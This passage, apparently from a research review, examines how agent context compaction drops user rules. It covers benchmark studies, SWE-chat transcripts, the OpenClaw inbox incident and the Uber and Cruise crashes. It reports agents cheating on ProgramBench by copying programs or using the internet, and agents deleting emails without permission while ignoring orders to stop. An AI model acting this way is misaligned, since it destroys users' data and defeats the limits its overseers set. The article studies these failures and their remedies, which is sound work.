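4. When the context fills up again, the agent summarises the old summary together with everything that has happened since.

The agent usually keeps the full log on disk, but going back to it for every request would be slow and expensive. For an 800,000-token log and a 100,000-token summary, Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that each request would take 26 minutes and cost $13 with Claude Fable 5.

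The model writes the summary before it receives the next request, so it has to predict what will matter. A rule it leaves out can't appear in later summaries unless someone repeats it. If each summary kept a rule with probability 0.9, the rule would have a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries.

The summary's purpose also affects what the model keeps. In the default prompt on Anthropic's developer page *Compaction*, the stated purpose is to continue the task. The prompt calls for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." but doesn't mention rules. OpenAI's prompt for its Codex agent, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), lists constraints, but only as one of several items in a handoff to another model.

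Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any without permission. A summary that reads "reviewed 200 of 460 emails; next, review the rest" contains enough for the agent to continue, but omits the rule it needs to continue in the way the user wanted. If the summary had also left out which emails the agent had reviewed, the agent could look through the inbox again, but it wouldn't find the rule there.

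### Long tasks with steady scores

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested compaction on realistic tasks that take hours. Agents had to reproduce research papers (PaperBench), rebuild existing programs without seeing their code (ProgramBench) or train small language models (PostTrainBench). The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. At the highest, GPT-5.4 compacted about twice and Opus less than once. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens, and their scores barely changed with the threshold.

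Low compaction thresholds hurt GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, more than the other models. It scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Its ProgramBench score stayed flat, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to show a trend for any model. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely filled its context enough to need compaction.

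None of the four alternatives that Salle and colleagues tried did better than the default, in which the model summarises its own work, and some did worse. GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when the researchers removed its earlier reasoning before it wrote the summary, and also when a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summary instead. Neither change clearly affected Opus. With only three papers and two runs per setting, the tests could have missed smaller effects.

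### Three rules on ProgramBench

ProgramBench also has three rules against cheating, which appear only in the first message: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The researchers had a language model check each summary for these rules. A person checked 110 of the summaries and mostly agreed with the model. In most disagreements, the model had counted a rule as present and the person had not, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

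On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth. This happened even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The models differed widely:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

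Part of the rise between the first compaction and the tenth probably comes from the mix of models. The GPT models lost more rules than Opus from the start, and they compacted more often, so they produced more of the later summaries.

The benchmark scores did not reflect these losses, because ProgramBench tests whether the finished program works, not how the agent built it. When Salle and colleagues scored every run that broke a rule as zero, the average fell as compactions accumulated. But runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives an agent more chances to break a rule.

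### Whether lost rules led to cheating

Salle and colleagues state in their main results that cheating began before the first compaction, which would mean that rules lost in compaction could not have started it. Their more detailed count shows that this is true for Opus but not for the GPT models. The table gives the number of runs in which an agent broke a rule, grouped by when it first did so.

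| First violation | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any compaction | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| After a summary with the rule | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After a summary without it | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Opus usually broke a rule within the first 30 or so steps of a run of about 1,400, while the rule was still in its context. The GPT models mostly broke rules that their summaries had already left out. But the summaries left out most of the rules, so most violations would have involved a missing rule even if its absence had no effect.

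For a fairer test, the researchers checked each rule at each compaction to see whether the agent broke it before the next compaction. They excluded runs in which the agent had cheated before its first compaction. Agents broke a rule that was missing from the summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule that was still there in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). If losing a rule had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about a third of the time. All 26 violations broke the ban on using the internet. These runs show that compaction removes rules, but they don't establish how much cheating this causes.

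### When the next request breaks the rule

An agent rebuilding a program may go a long time without a reason to break a rule. Every run in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the agent such a reason. The run starts with a rule, continues with unrelated work and ends with a request to do something the rule forbids, such as emailing a contract to a lawyer outside the company. A program then checks the agent's final action. The table shows how often each model took the forbidden action in 27 runs per setting.

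| Model | Never given the rule | Rule in full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

A single compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 30%, which undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than when they were never given the rule, but with 27 runs each, these differences could be due to chance.

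After compaction, agents broke local policies in 50% of runs but familiar norms in only 6%. Five of the nine rules were local policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four were norms that the models already tend to follow, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A model has no reason to refuse a $150 purchase if it doesn't know about the limit. Safety tests that use only familiar norms would therefore miss most of this problem.

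Chen also examined whether the missing rule caused the violations. Across 81 runs with compaction, agents never broke the rule in the 18 runs where the summary kept it, but broke it in 40% of the 63 runs where the summary left it out. Summaries without the rule might have been worse in other ways, so Chen edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when it was removed from the summary, and in none when it was put back into the same summary. This is much stronger evidence of cause than the timing of violations on ProgramBench.

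GLM-5.1's perfect record in the table seems to come from its summaries. It broke rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. The model that acts on the summary also matters, since DeepSeek broke rules in 93% of runs with DeepSeek's summaries and Claude in 33%. Each of these percentages comes from only 15 runs.

### Rules buried in long conversations

The August study, *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether "side constraints" survive compaction. These are instructions that limit how an agent may work without changing its main goal, such as "draft my emails, but let me send them". The researchers placed 15 such rules in long histories and found that, on average, 17% survived one compaction. This average includes two simple methods, one that keeps only the last five turns and one that deletes less informative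 words, which preserved almost no rules. Summaries written by language models preserved about 23% on average.

The table shows the percentage of rules that survived with two of the models. "Pi" is a prompt used by the agent OpenClaw, and it has a separate heading for constraints and preferences.

| Model and prompt | Tool-using agent | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
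| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini worked on histories of 220,000 tokens and gpt-oss-120b on histories of 100,000, so the rows don't compare the models under equal conditions. The chat histories were also unusual, because the researchers made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations. But the methods also lost rules in more natural histories. In 126 cases where a real bug report contained a rule and an agent had then worked on the bug, no method kept more than 28.6% of the rules.

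Summaries most often dropped rules near the start of a history, which is where people tend to state them. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the rules in the first message of the tool-using histories, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that a rule is more likely to survive when it is close to the request for a summary.

Keeping the whole history doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a test of six rules, gpt-oss-120b was free to act as it chose, and it complied in 28% of cases without the rule, 32% after compaction and 73% with the rule somewhere in the full history. Adding the rule after the summary raised compliance to almost 100%.

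A reported incident in which OpenClaw deleted a user's emails prompted a further experiment. Agents were told to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but to delete nothing until given permission. No agent deleted anything before compaction, which replaced the session's history with a summary. Afterwards, agents deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the rule and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. The sessions shared 20 different summaries, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent runs would.

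### Comparing the three designs

| | Chen | Wang and colleagues | Salle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Short, written for the test | 100,000 or 220,000 tokens, mostly assembled | The agent's own work |
| Length of summary | Strict, low word limit | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| What follows | A forbidden request | A request that tests the rule | The rest of the task |

Chen's strict limit on summary length leaves little room for rules. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that still contained the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main figure of 30% therefore applies to very short summaries. Testing only one compaction can also understate the risk, since violations reached 78% after four rounds.

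Lack of space doesn't explain the losses in the other two studies. Wang and colleagues' language models typically wrote summaries of several hundred tokens, with no fixed limit, and could have stated the rule in one more sentence.

Stronger models seem to lose fewer rules. Opus kept about five sixths of them, even over several compactions, while most of Wang and colleagues' summaries came from smaller models. But GPT-5.4, also a strong model, lost more than half. None of the studies tested the leading models from late 2026.

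The violation rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Chen's 30% is the chance that an agent breaks a rule when someone asks it to. Salle and colleagues' 0.6% is the chance that an agent breaks a missing rule between one compaction and the next, when often nothing prompts it to. In practice, an agent's risk depends on how often it loses rules and how often its work would lead it to break them.

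### Keeping rules outside the summary

As one remedy, Wang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to preserve every lasting constraint in the chat histories. This raised the rules' survival rate from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B.

Keeping the rules out of the summary worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting rule into a separate list and add the list after the summary. The list kept 90–95% of the rules, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Reading the user messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

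Chen's version, called constraint pinning, puts the exact wording of the rules back after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, or less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Because the context is processed again at every turn, this adds up to about 2,350 tokens over 50 turns, which is still small. Pinning also didn't make the agents refuse legitimate requests, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

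Some existing agents protect part of the conversation in a similar way. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, Mistral Vibe puts earlier user messages back beside the summary. Hermes protects the first three messages, which saves rules given at the start but not those added later. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rereads a project's main instruction file from disk after compaction. Anthropic warns that rules given only in conversation can disappear and advises users to put them in this file. Anthropic explains elsewhere that rules tied to particular files are also lost in the summary and return only when the agent works on a matching file again.

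In some systems, a user could also read the summary and repeat whatever is missing. OpenAI, however, returns the compacted history in an encrypted form that people are not meant to read.

All these remedies depend on recognising the rule. Chen's method needs a rule that someone can quote, so it can't protect an expectation that nobody has put into words. Wang and colleagues' small model reads only the user's messages and would miss a policy in a document the agent opens. Its instructions also exclude anything that applies only to the current task, which might include "don't act until I tell you to" in the inbox or the ban on copying in ProgramBench. The researchers report results for the rules they inserted, not for those in real bug reports.

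A list of rules can also become too long or out of date. Chen found no violations when the relevant rule was pinned among 15 others, but Anthropic recommends keeping instruction files under 200 lines because models follow longer ones less reliably. Wang and colleagues' procedure only adds rules to its list, so a rule the user later withdraws would stay on it.

Agents sometimes break rules they can still see. When Wang and colleagues repeated the inbox rule right after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, and Opus broke ProgramBench's rules before any compaction. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a hook, a program that runs before the agent acts and can block the action. A hook can stop an agent that has forgotten the rule from deleting emails without permission, but a hook that can tell whether a program is an original implementation is much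 harder to write.

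## Records of agents in use and reports of failures

Programmers keep adding instructions during a session with a coding agent, such as "leave the login page alone" or "show me the plan before you start". These instructions come from real work instead of a test, so the transcripts show what compaction removes in ordinary use. Accident reports cover single failures, often in more detail than an experiment would.

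### Instructions in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues supplemented their benchmark tests with SWE-chat, a collection of transcripts from people working with coding agents. They sampled 44 sessions in which Claude Code had compacted its history into a summary at least once, and examined 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them.

Claude Sonnet 5 read the conversation up to the compaction and listed each constraint that still applied, quoting the user's exact words. It was instructed to leave out vague goals, anything the user had withdrawn, and anything only the agent had said. In a separate step, the model was given only this list and the summary, and judged whether an agent with just the summary would still follow each constraint. It then sorted the constraints by kind, based on their wording alone.

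The table shows the losses for three kinds of constraint and how often the agent later broke the constraints that came up again.

| Kind of constraint | Lost from the summary | Broken later, if lost | Broken later, if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% | None came up | 10 of 45 |
| How to work | 35.9% | 4 of 7 | 3 of 19 |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 19 |
| All, including other kinds | 19% | 7 of 24 | 26 of 137 |

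The instructions lost most often were the ones that are hardest to recover. An agent can tell from the code which features it has already built, but not that the user wanted to review each phase before the next one began. Some losses may have been harmless, because a user could have put the same rule in the project's instruction file, which Claude Code rereads after compaction. The judge saw only the summary, so it would still have counted the rule as lost.

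GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the judging and counted 24.5% of the constraints as lost. The two models agreed on 89% of the constraints, and both judged that constraints on how to work and what to leave alone were lost far more often than constraints on what to build. This difference is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

The 81% survival rate is much higher than the 17% Wang and colleagues measured for rules they inserted into long histories. Part of the reason is that over a third of the constraints in SWE-chat described what to build, whereas Wang and colleagues tested only limits on how an agent may work. But even instructions about how to work survived 64% of the time in SWE-chat, so the models that wrote the summaries and the prompts they were given probably mattered too.

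Salle and colleagues found that agents broke 29% of the lost constraints that came up again and 19% of the kept ones, but chance alone would produce a difference this large more than a quarter of the time. The gap was widest for instructions about how to work, but the seven lost cases there are too few to support a conclusion. In 26 of the 33 violations, the summary had kept the constraint, so perfect summaries could have prevented at most seven. The study did not measure whether the losses made the finished software worse.

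### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to an email inbox. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. The agent had worked this way on a small test inbox for weeks. On the real inbox, it began deleting emails in bulk. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

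A screenshot supports part of this story. Willison (2026), who reproduced one of Yue's posts on a blog, says the screenshot shows the agent's commands alongside Yue's messages. One command was meant to trash every email from before 15 February that was not on the agent's list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what the agent was doing, and over the next three minutes told it three times to stop, but it carried on.

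The explanation comes from Yue, who wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost the original instruction in the process. The screenshot doesn't show the summary, so it can't confirm this. According to Windows Central, Yue had also searched the agent's instruction files beforehand and deleted the lines telling it to "be proactive", but may have missed some. After deleting the emails, the agent acknowledged violating the instructions, but it could have learned of the violation from Yue's complaint, so the acknowledgment doesn't show whether the instruction was in its context when it deleted them.

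Yue's explanation is plausible, because in the experiment Wang and colleagues based on this incident, agents deleted emails without permission only after compaction. But losing the original instruction wouldn't explain why the agent ignored new orders to stop. Those messages may have waited in a queue while the agent worked through its commands, which would be a separate fault.

If Yue is right about the cause, testing the agent on the small inbox could never have revealed the problem. Suppose a test inbox holds 50 emails of 500 tokens each, and the agent compacts its history at 150,000 tokens. Each test uses about 25,000 tokens, so the agent never compacts. In an inbox of 5,000 emails, it reaches the threshold after about 300. A tester could lower the threshold to 10,000 tokens, so that the agent compacts even with 50 emails, and check whether it still waits for permission.

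### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber was driving itself when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before.

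To predict where an object would go, the software classified it as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then usually combined a typical goal for that class, such as following a lane, with the object's earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. A single position doesn't show whether something is moving. If a person is 6 metres from a lane and 4.5 metres from it one second later, the two positions suggest that the person will reach the lane in another three seconds.

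| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
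| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software had no reason to discard the object's past positions just because it was unsure what the object was. This was truncation, because the software treated a newly classified object as if it had only just appeared. As a result, it used the least history when it was least sure what it was seeing.

Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a fraction of a second of history, but it still predicted movement along the left lane because that is where a vehicle or bicycle would normally go. It also was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

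A longer view of the road would not have helped either. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at about 72 km/h. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits. If it had recognised the danger, it could have stopped within the space it could see, as the rules for robots with limited sight require.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid the woman only by braking harder than those limits allowed. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to avoid violent stops for false alarms and to let the operator take over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The software then sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

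The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She had been streaming a television show and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

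The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures to keep them alert, all of which the agency attributed to a poor safety culture. They also included the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. The statement of cause doesn't mention the discarded positions, but in a separate finding the NTSB criticised Uber for not managing the risk that the software would misclassify a pedestrian and mispredict her path.

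Uber's software also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the software was driving the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than about 16 km/h in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran newer software on the sensor data from the crash. The newer software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. But Uber had made many other changes by then, including removing the one-second delay, so the result doesn't show how much the retained positions contributed.

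### The Cruise dragging case

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled forward with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for the company, and Cruise (2024) included a redacted version of Exponent's report in a filing with California regulators.

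Exponent found that the taxi neither classified nor tracked the woman after hitting her, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software also used an inaccurate position for her at impact, which contributed to the collision being wrongly classified as a side impact. The taxi therefore pulled over towards the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software treated that position as an invalid stopping place.

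*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the commissioned reports. The taxi lost track of the pedestrian two seconds before hitting her, then tracked her only intermittently. After the collision it stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then moved again, and remote staff connected only when it was already pulling over. It stopped for good because the trapped pedestrian had caused a wheel to slip, which the software registered as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

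Unlike in Tempe, changes of classification did not affect what the taxi did after the collision. Exponent explains that Cruise's software responded to any struck object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The taxi went wrong because its software had the wrong position for the woman and then no position at all. Koopman argues that the taxi had enough recent evidence of a struck pedestrian to justify staying still until remote staff had checked. The controllers that plan for hidden pedestrians would treat a person who had just gone out of view as still nearby. Their fallback is to stop, whereas the taxi's included moving to a different stopping place.

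### How often such failures happen

These cases show that agents in use can fail when they lose or discard some of their information about the past. The data from the two cars also show the steps that led to each crash, while the cause of the inbox incident is less certain. But a single case is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The San Francisco crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, according to the report that Cruise released. If such injuries happen at random and at a constant rate, that record is compatible with any rate from about one per million miles to one per 200 million miles. The record also omits every occasion when a car lost track of someone without hurting them.

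Many successful runs can be just as uninformative. The NTSB notes that Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If nobody crossed in front of the car away from a crosswalk on most of those trips, those trips could not have exposed the fault. Similarly, Yue's tests could not expose a fault in compaction if the agent never compacted its history.

The number of published incidents also depends on who notices and reports them. *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, relies on one press article about Yue's posts, and the database created it almost four months after the event. An agent that deletes a less prominent person's emails may leave no public record. Twenty reports would mean about 200 failures if people report one in ten, but about 200,000 if they report one in 10,000.

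Transcripts of ordinary sessions also record losses that nobody would report. In SWE-chat, about half of the lost constraints never came up again, so the user had no reason to notice the loss. But Salle and colleagues chose only sessions with a compaction, so their figures don't show what share of all coding sessions lose an instruction.
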